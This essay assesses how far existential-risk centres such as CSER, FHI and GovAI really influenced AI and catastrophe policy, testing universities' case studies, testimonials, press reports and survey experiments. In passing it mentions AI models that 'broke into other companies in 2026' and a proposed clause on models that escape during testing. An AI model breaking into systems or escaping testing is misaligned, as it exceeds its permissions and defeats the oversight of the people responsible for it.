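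Cambridge cited the launch of the group's inquiry into long-term policymaking as evidence that the group was having an effect. The group never published the inquiry, although a nearly finished draft exists, according to Hilton's 2025 review. Cambridge left out what seems a stronger example, the House of Lords committee on extreme risks, which the group considered its one significant success of that period.

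Lord Bird's testimonial is similarly hard to assess. Cambridge reported him as saying that without CSER his campaign would not have started and the draft bill would not exist. Yet the group recorded that he already had plans for a bill in March 2019, the month he visited CSER to discuss it. He had become the group's co-chair in February and might have got the idea from its members earlier. It would help to know what he had planned before he met anyone from Cambridge.

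### Several claims to the same work

Cambridge also claimed that CSER inspired the Finnish government to commission the 2017 report *Existential Risk: Diplomacy and Governance*. The source for this claim is a testimonial from a professor of international relations at Tampere University. The Future of Humanity Institute, whose account begins at a later stage, announced after a workshop in Oxford that the Global Priorities Project would develop the workshop's results as part of its work for Finland's foreign ministry.

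According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Existential Risks Executive Summary* (2017), three workshops in Oxford and Helsinki produced more than 100 proposals, and over 50 researchers and policymakers helped choose the final three. The acknowledgments list Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Catherine Rhodes of CSER among dozens of others, and name the ministry as the funder.

These accounts are compatible. Someone from CSER could have suggested the idea to a Finnish official, who then hired the Global Priorities Project to carry it out. But CSER's claim doesn't mention that another organization produced the report. The official who approved the funding is best placed to confirm who inspired it.

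Cambridge and Oxford both claimed credit for *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* in their case studies on CSER and FHI. The report's 26 authors include four people from the staff list in each case study. Cambridge acknowledged FHI as a co-author. Oxford described the report as FHI research conducted with "NGOs and other academic partners" and did not name CSER. Only Cambridge claimed specific effects for the report, including the official citations and a change in how AI companies publish research.

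Cambridge submitted another case study, *Artificial Intelligence governance, ethics, and foresight*, for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a sister center that studies AI more broadly. Cambridge claimed credit for the same parliamentary recommendation for an AI commission that Oxford had claimed for FHI. It also claimed influence on the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, while admitting that the Leverhulme Centre was one of many organizations lobbying for such a body. CSER's guide to policy work, by Rios Rojas and colleagues, also lists the establishment of that body among its examples of achievements.

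The Leverhulme Centre has the best evidence of the three. Cora Govett, a civil servant responsible for digital regulation, wrote that its director, Stephen Cave, had "heavily shaped" the new body's early program of work. Govett had been on the government team involved, and her statement is specific enough for colleagues to confirm or deny. It is better evidence about the body's early work than about why the government created it.

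### OpenAI's delayed release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs, but published only a small version. It released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model that November. Cambridge told the assessors that OpenAI had delayed publication "in accordance with the CSER recommendation" in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The paper had suggested assessing some research for risks before publishing it.

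OpenAI's explanation at the time fits part of this claim. It feared that people would use GPT-2 to produce deceptive or abusive text on a large scale, the kind of misuse the report describes. But it attributed the decision to its own Charter of April 2018, in which it had said that safety and security concerns would probably lead it to publish less. It called the delay an experiment and hoped it would start a discussion about how AI researchers should publish.

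The report may still have influenced the decision, but calling the idea "the CSER recommendation" is misleading. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the report, worked at OpenAI when it came out, and its lead author, Miles Brundage, moved there from FHI later in 2018. OpenAI was therefore following advice that its own employees had helped to write, and they might have given the same advice without CSER. Even if OpenAI cited the report, that would not show how much CSER had contributed.

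The person Cambridge relied on to support this claim came from the Partnership on AI, which then worked with CSER on publication norms. They could probably describe the debate that followed GPT-2, but someone at OpenAI would know much more about the reasons for the delay. The claim that AI researchers changed their behavior as a result is also uncertain. In August 2019, before OpenAI had released the full model, two recent graduates published their own copy of it.

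Cambridge also claimed in the Leverhulme Centre's case study to have influenced OpenAI's Charter, through a workshop in Oxford in February 2018 and other contacts with OpenAI. As evidence it cited the Charter itself, in which OpenAI warns against competitive races to develop AI, as the Centre's researchers had done. OpenAI said it had refined its strategy over two years with feedback from many people inside and outside the company. The researchers could well have been among them, but a shared concern about races is weak evidence that they were.

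Oxford made a similar claim about a 2020 report on how AI developers can prove that they are acting responsibly. The university described the contributors as "researchers at FHI led by Miles Brundage" and noted that OpenAI had promised to adopt several of the report's recommendations. According to Oxford's staff list, Brundage had left the university 20 months before the report appeared. FHI researchers did contribute to it, but so did OpenAI staff, so some of the advice OpenAI promised to follow came from its own employees.

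### Influence and failure that go unreported

Case studies can also understate a center's influence. Rios Rojas and colleagues point out that a conversation may improve an official's understanding without producing a result that researchers can trace. Cambridge's case study leaves out CSER's work for the Cabinet Office and the World Health Organization. That work could have come too late to include, or the university might have lacked evidence it was free to use. The REF has procedures for confidential material, but an official may not want to put anything in writing.

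Without a panel to write for, the parliamentary group was modest in its 2020 assessment. Hilton wrote that it was hard to judge whether the staff had done a good job or just been lucky. Brian and Hilton had expected to write in the next report that more people were talking about their ideas but nothing significant had changed, and they were somewhat surprised to have policy successes to include. This candor makes the group look less effective than centers that describe similar work more confidently, so donors who compare organizations by their own reports may penalize the honest ones.

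Failures are even harder to find. Before the 2019 election, researchers at FHI and CSER signed a letter to party leaders and their manifesto writers. The group reported that it had "no evidence that this influenced manifestos", and that a last-minute veto had stopped a plan to approach Downing Street. Neither university mentioned the letter in its case study, and the REF did not require them to. Universities pick their best examples for case studies, so readers can't use them to work out how often the centers' efforts succeed.

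Hilton's 2025 review is unusual in listing "None" under key impact for the months when the group had no staff. It also mentions a less obvious failure, which donors would find more useful than another list of parliamentary events. After a change of staff in 2022, the group worked more on defense and Ukraine, and Hilton thought that donors interested in existential risk might for a while have been paying for work that did not closely match their interests.

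### The network that "took over Washington"

In September 2023 Laurie Clarke of Politico reported that Silicon Valley "doomers" were shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans. A month later, Brendan Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI staff in government, under a headline about a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers that "took over Washington". The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which placed fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics told Bordelon that these fellows might draw lawmakers' attention to distant catastrophes and to licensing rules that would protect the leading AI companies from competition.

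Bordelon's evidence of access was good because he identified the funder, the organization and the offices where the fellows worked, so anyone could check them. Horizon replied that it helps government get technical expertise and does not tell its fellows which policies to support. A program could still influence policy by choosing people who already share its funders' concerns. But showing that fellows changed policy would require finding a bill or amendment that an office would have written differently without them. Congress never passed the licensing rules that the critics feared.

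Outside money for congressional staff was not unusual either. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in Congress since the 1970s. That December Bordelon reported that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies were helping to pay for AI fellows in Senate offices through the same association. Funding alone does not prove control of the Senate, since both the companies and the people who wanted to regulate them were paying for staff there.

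In another article that month, Bordelon reported his strongest evidence, a recording of an internal RAND meeting in which staff discussed their part in drafting President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. RAND confirmed its involvement and defended it as part of its normal work advising government. The order required companies to report safety tests on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold that California later used. People describing their work to colleagues have less reason to exaggerate than people writing for a grade, and the staff's claim concerned particular provisions of the order.

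The claim is still about RAND. RAND's link to FHI is Matheny's time there many years before he ran RAND, and its link to the wider network is the more than $15 million it received from Open Philanthropy in 2023. Crediting FHI with the order would mean crediting it with everything its former employees did for the rest of their careers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which suggests that any control the network had over Washington was brief.

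Journalists and critics also benefit from making the network look powerful. Journalists get a better story from a takeover than from a fellowship program, and companies that oppose regulation gain if safety rules look like the private project of a few rich donors. The centers have little reason to object strongly, because an accusation of great influence could reassure their funders. In a paper on global risks, the Government of Canada (2023) made a more careful claim about attention, for which the evidence is much better. It said that billionaires' endorsements, the effective altruism movement, and the prominence of FHI and CSER had helped the idea of existential risk gain momentum, while skepticism about its philosophy and its supporters' motives was growing.

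### How to read a claim of influence

The same checks work for a center's annual report, a university's case study and a newspaper investigation:

- Find out what changed. Verbs such as "informed", "shaped" and "engaged" can describe a meeting that had no effect.
- Compare the claim with its source. A web page about a talk is evidence that somebody gave a talk.
- Ask what the witness saw in person, and whether the witness works with the center, funds it or receives its money.
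- Put the dates in order, including the dates when people changed jobs.
- Search for the same achievement in other organizations' reports, and for what the same people told a different audience.
- When the claim is about a "network", replace that word with the name of one organization and see whether the sentence is still true.

Cambridge wrote in a case study that CSER researchers had contributed to a partnership between a biosecurity program at St Catharine's College, Cambridge, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Lord Browne, a former British defence secretary who was vice-chair of the Initiative, said in a testimonial that the partnership had "significantly increased their respective influences on biosecurity policy leadership" in Europe and North America. The case study names no policy that changed as a result. Browne was also partly praising his own organization, and CSER was only a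 contributor to the partnership. His testimonial may show only that the Nuclear Threat Initiative valued working with Cambridge.

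## The argument that attention was the main achievement

The case that the centers won attention rather than policy has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Governments pay much more attention to catastrophic risk than they did in 2005.
2. The centers were a substantial cause of the change.
3. The laws, budgets and procedures that anyone can trace to the centers are few and modest.
4. So raising the profile of catastrophic risk was the centers' main achievement.

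Even if all the premises are true, the conclusion does not follow, because calling attention the main achievement requires comparing it with policy by a common measure. One clause requiring a company to test its models might prevent more harm than many speeches. The argument also depends on the assumptions that attention does some good and that a center can achieve nothing besides attention and policy.

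Hardly anyone seems to defend the whole argument, but people in or near the field have made parts of it. Sandberg writes that many of FHI's topics "once elicited sneers of derision" but some years later were inside the Overton window, the range of ideas that respectable people are willing to discuss. That is a claim about attention, though Sandberg also credits FHI with significant policy impact. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff describe a similar rise from a niche to a mainstream movement, in a history that is mostly about money, people and standing.

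The clearest statement of the pattern is a prediction by Sam Hilton, who began running the parliamentary group for future generations in 2019. Hilton expected the first impact reports to say that people were talking more about the group's ideas but "nothing significant has changed yet because policy change is difficult and slow". In the introduction to Brian and Hilton's 2021 report, Hilton wrote, "This is not what has happened." The group could point to two government promises, one British and one Scottish. Four years later, Hilton judged that policy had changed less than hoped and lowered the scores for both promises. The 2019 prediction was therefore wrong about Britain but nearly right about Scotland.

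### Whether the attention would have come anyway

*My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, a forum post from late 2023, argues that society will give AI "something approaching both the attention and diligence it deserves", partly without more help from specialists in the risk. If this is right, the centers have been taking credit for attention they did not cause.

The post's example, President Biden's executive order on AI, is weak evidence for a spontaneous response because staff at RAND, which Open Philanthropy helped fund, helped draft it. The AI companies' own products would be a better example. ChatGPT and the models that broke into other companies in 2026 alarmed people who had never heard of FHI.

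Campos and Schiff also treat ChatGPT as the turning point, and list three events that amplified the concern in the spring of 2023: FLI's letter calling for a pause, Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, and the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk. Existential-risk organizations arranged the letter and the statement. They were ready because they had spent years building contacts, raising money and developing arguments, so they probably led politicians to worry about extinction sooner, even if politicians would have done so eventually.

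The value of attention depends on what governments did with it, so judging it requires looking at policy too. If ministers would have begun to take the danger seriously in 2026 instead of 2023 without the centers, then the centers gave governments three years' notice. This helped a good deal in Brussels, because negotiators were settling the AI Act in 2023 and would have found it much harder to reopen a finished law. A country that spent the three years on summits and speeches gained very little.

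If the attention would have come anyway, the centers achieved less overall, but attention might still be the largest part of what they did achieve. This objection therefore doesn't support the view that the centers' policy work is underrated.

### Whether it is too early to count

There were no binding laws on advanced AI in December 2021. Five years later the EU, California, New York and Illinois each have one, although two of these take effect only in January 2027. It was therefore too early in 2021 to conclude that attention never leads to law.

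Slow effects are normal in this kind of work. Hilton, posting as weeatquince, wrote that changes to how governments function "can be very very slow" and wanted organizations to check their results after five and ten years. Such checks can find effects that few outsiders would look for. The group's list of impacts includes a cross-party union on strategic foresight that members of Ukraine's parliament set up in May 2022. The union was still bringing in senior politicians in September 2024 and held a joint event with the British group in December 2025. Hilton had not worked on it or studied it closely, so its effect on Ukrainian policy is unknown.

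Policy gains can also stall or shrink over time. Scotland still did not have its promised commissioner after four and a half years, and New York's maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million between the legislature's vote and the governor's signature. Credit also becomes harder to establish, as it did for the parliamentary group, and a center whose idea takes fifteen years to become law will probably have no provable claim to it by then. Delay is a good reason to suspect that the centers did more than the record shows, but it is no basis for estimating how much more.

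People can also excuse any record by saying it is too early to judge, so those who make this argument should name a date and a test. Illinois will require independent audits of large AI developers from 2028. If by 2030 no auditor has made a developer change its safety plan, and FEMA, the American disaster agency, has still not published the strategy for global catastrophes that Congress required, the argument will be less convincing.

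### Influence through people

Field-building means developing the researchers, organizations, funding and careers that a subject needs. It may be the centers' largest achievement, but counting speeches and statutes does not measure it.

FHI deliberately trained young researchers. From 2018 its Research Scholars Programme gave them two years at the institute, and FHI also paid for doctoral students in subjects from law to zoology. Sandberg estimated that FHI offered only about 30% of its hires the chance to stay after their first contract. This policy was meant to let the institute take chances on unusual people, but it also sent a steady supply of former staff to other organizations.

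GovAI, the team that left FHI in 2021, is now the most productive of its offshoots in this respect. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), it ended that year with 40 full-time staff, about as many as FHI had at its peak, and spent $11.9 million, nearly twice as much as in 2024. It hosted 81 fellows for three months each, although the director's introduction to the report gives the number as 74. Applications for these places rose from 670 in 2023 to 9,700 in 2024 and 18,000 in 2025. GovAI also lent staff to the British science department and the OECD. Former fellows and scholars have gone to the US Senate, the EU's AI Office, the US Department of Commerce and FLI.

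Jade Leung was in FHI's governance team when it began in 2017, co-wrote *Future Proof*, and then led the governance team at OpenAI. Leung is now chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute and the prime minister's adviser on AI. The institute has more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year, about three times the total of the grants that Sandberg lists for FHI's entire existence.

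The government would have hired somebody for the post anyway, so FHI deserves credit only for what Leung has done that the next candidate would not have done, not for that budget. About 60% of GovAI's former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after leaving, but that figure includes jobs at companies and think tanks as well as in government. The jump in applications came in the year after ChatGPT spread, so GovAI can't have caused much of it.

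GovAI's report for 2024 describes a survey of fellows in which the average respondent thought the fellowship had advanced their career by a year and increased their future impact by 50%. Nobody can check the 50% estimate. If the one-year estimate is right, many of them would have reached the same work a year later without GovAI. If each of the 36 fellows of 2024 arrived a year early, the field gained 36 years of work, slightly less than FHI's whole staff did in one year at its peak. That is a useful gain, but much smaller than the headcount alone suggests.

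New funders were part of the same achievement. Open Philanthropy had made $330 million in grants to reduce AI risk by 2023, according to Campos and Schiff, and Bostrom's book had helped persuade the foundation's head that the subject was serious. But Open Philanthropy also paid for FHI's expansion and much of what grew out of it, so listing the funder and the offshoots as separate successes would count part of the achievement twice. Sandberg adds that for many topics FHI's outside associates did "the lion's share of field building".

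Trained people, like attention, improve public safety only if they change decisions. But they last longer than attention, since a minister's interest in extinction usually ends with the minister's job, while a civil servant may stay for twenty years. The evidence about them is also better, because anyone can look up who worked at FHI and where they work today, whereas nobody can identify a minister who would have been unconcerned if FHI had never existed. Someone who accepts premises 1 to 3 should probably conclude that attention and people together were the centers' main achievement, and would have trouble saying which came first.

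### Bad policies that never happened

The effect of work to prevent human extinction is hard to observe, because extinction can happen only once and would leave nobody to learn from it. Campos and Schiff contrast this with environmental work, where donors can measure carbon dioxide or water quality to see whether a grant helped. A policy that officials considered and dropped is almost as hard to observe. A center's most valuable work might have been persuading a department to drop a terrible idea in an informal conversation that neither side had reason to record.

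Some prevented policies are in fact documented. Slovenia's draft article exempting general-purpose AI from the EU's rules and FLI's objections to it are both in writing. The ten-year ban on state AI laws that the US Senate struck out in July 2025 is another example, although any center claiming credit for that vote has to share it with state officials of both parties.

A center's claim to have prevented a bad policy is too convenient to accept on trust, because any organization can say that things would have been worse without it. A center that can talk officials out of a bad policy can also talk them out of a good one, and that would be equally invisible. A sensible rule would be to count a prevented policy only when there is a draft, a vote or a statement from an official who changed course.

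### When attention does harm

Some critics deny that official concern about extinction is an achievement. In Scientific American in 2023, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender complained that AI executives had met President Biden, made "several toothless voluntary commitments" and hinted at an apocalypse instead of dealing with real dangers. On this view, concern can replace action, because summits and promises make governments look busy and companies look responsible.

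Later events support the complaint in some places more than others. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to publish frameworks for managing the worst risks of their models. California has required large developers to publish such plans since January 2026, so a voluntary promise became a legal duty there in under two years. A cynic could answer that the law requires little more than the companies had already offered. Britain, which hosted the summit before Seoul, fits Hanna and Bender's complaint better. Its ministers promised binding rules in 2024 but had introduced no bill a year later.

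A more serious charge is that publicity about powerful AI encouraged people to build it. The best evidence is that, before most politicians had heard of the subject, the people who most feared the technology had close ties to those building it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), founded in 2000, was one of the first organizations to work on extinction from AI. According to Campos and Schiff, its founder Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, MIRI's main donor, who became DeepMind's first investor. Elon Musk, who paid for FLI's first grants in 2015, helped found OpenAI the same year. Dario Amodei led safety work at OpenAI and then left to start Anthropic.

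The field has argued about this for years without settling it. Critics of Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI say it helped OpenAI succeed and so sped up a dangerous race. Defenders say OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere and that the grant bought some influence over its attention to safety. Lightcone Infrastructure, which supports the field, shut down one of its core programs partly because it could not tell whether the program had helped or merely accelerated AI.

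*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation for the recent surge in AI investment, which is that ChatGPT attracted the investors and their investment then made people more afraid. That is convincing for the period after 2022, when ChatGPT could attract investors on its own. It does not explain 2010, when very few investors wanted to fund a company whose stated aim was human-level AI, and one introduction, like DeepMind's to Thiel, could matter a great deal. DeepMind might have found another backer, but if that would have taken a year or two longer, the early warnings may have brought the danger closer, and later government attention would not obviously make up for that. The centers are less to blame than MIRI, since they did not make the introduction to Thiel.

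### Whether extinction talk displaces present harms

The most common complaint is that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and fake pornography. *Nature* told its readers in a 2023 editorial to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* applies this complaint to poorer countries, and quotes a description of rich countries as concerned with minimizing future suffering "while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), by a former academic director of CSER, asks why people cannot worry about both kinds of risk and how they are connected.

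Narratives about AI's existential risks could, in principle, distract people from its immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested whether they do. Between February and June 2024, Hoes and Gilardi recruited 10,800 people through the survey site Prolific: 3,000 Americans for Study 1, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for Study 2, and 4,800 Americans for Study 3. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ only in subject.

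Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. In the later studies they also rated how likely each harm was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The table shows how much the existential headlines moved the ratings, compared with reading nothing. The figures in brackets are P-values adjusted for the number of tests, and low values mean chance is an unlikely explanation.

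| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 (under 0.01) | | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 (under 0.01) | | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The adjustment matters because Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. Even if headlines had no effect, 69 tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce three or four apparent effects by chance.

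Only one figure supports the critics. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that just missed statistical significance after adjustment. Study 3, which was larger, did not repeat the result. Calculations from its published numbers suggest that its results are hard to reconcile with a true fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale. In every group, participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

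This is good evidence that alarming headlines don't make ordinary readers dismiss bias and job losses, at least for the few minutes after they read them. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes stated the finding more cautiously than the paper's title does, saying only that talk of distant dangers does not "automatically" make people less alert to current ones. The experiments can't show what happens in a ministry, where officials have limited time and must choose which meetings to take, and no one has run a comparable experiment on governments.

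Grunewald (2023), in *Attention on AI X-Risk Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI*, argues that concern about extinction has probably not drawn attention away from current harms outside the laboratory either. Attention is limited, but the time a committee spends on extinction might otherwise have gone to railways rather than biased software. A legislator who becomes worried about one danger from AI may also start asking about the others.

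The critics' best institutional evidence comes from the EU, which postponed its rules for uses such as recruitment but kept the original dates for general-purpose models. The drafters of its code also made assessing some risks to fundamental rights optional, while assessing the risk of loss of control remained compulsory. Both decisions fit the claim that concern about extinction displaced concern about other harms. But companies and the American government were pressing the EU to weaken its rules at the time, and they would have opposed regulation without FHI's arguments. To show that talk of extinction was responsible, critics would have to find officials who gave it as their reason for relaxing the other rules.

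Attention to one danger could also displace attention to others that the centers study. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, an academic said that the books by Tegmark and Bostrom contain "wonderful stories" that are easy to talk about, but that this does not make them the greatest risk. Supervolcanoes and slow failures of several systems at once have no comparable stories, so the centers may have won attention for the catastrophe that was easiest to picture.

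### Broad awareness or narrow requests

Campaigners with limited money have to choose between continuing to warn the public about extinction and spending the next year asking one government department for a specific change. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that the extinction message has reached its limits with the public. It has not produced sustained mobilization, the paper argues, because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and see no connection to their own lives. In message tests with 1,063 people, messages about nearer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health, did better.

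The result fits what Hoes and Gilardi's participants already worried about. The problem for the centers is that a campaign about jobs may win a law about jobs, which could leave the chance of extinction unchanged. The approach works best when one measure covers both concerns. Whistleblower protection, for example, covers engineers who report either a biased product or an uncontrollable one. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* goes further and argues that work on present problems would help to prevent longer-term catastrophes. That is plausible for weapons but much less so for a danger that no existing product poses.

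The parliamentary group tried both approaches in one year. By Brian and Hilton's rough estimate, its staff spent 25% of their time on the Today for Tomorrow campaign for a future generations bill and 12.5% on their paper about how Britain manages risk. The campaign brought 66 MPs to drop-in sessions and, by the group's count, produced 266 media pieces with a global reach of 92 million, but Parliament never passed the bill. The paper's launch drew a few dozen parliamentarians and officials, and the paper may have helped to change how the government assesses disasters. The paper had the better result with half the staff time and a tiny fraction of the publicity, though the comparison isn't entirely fair because an Act of Parliament is a much bigger request than a review of methods.

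In 2025 Hilton leaned more towards narrow requests than before, and thought that "more specific work on specific risks to future generations" could have had more impact. Hilton was comparing particular measures with general improvements to government, not rejecting publicity. Even the risk paper was rather general by that standard. A narrower project might have asked for one rule on laboratory safety or one stockpile.

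A center that asked only for things it could get within a year might never address the main danger. Narrow requests also need officials who are willing to listen. In 2005 almost none would have been, and FHI could hardly have started with a detailed amendment on a subject they thought was science fiction. Narrow requests become more useful once officials are paying attention. Congress already hears from around a hundred witnesses a year, so another open letter about AI adds little, but a detailed clause on models that escape during testing could add a lot.

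On other catastrophes, the centers are still closer to FHI's early position, when its subject had little public attention. Asking the Cabinet Office to add supervolcanoes to the National Risk Register would be a specific request that took little effort, and the next edition would show whether it had agreed. But very few voters have ever raised the risk with a minister.
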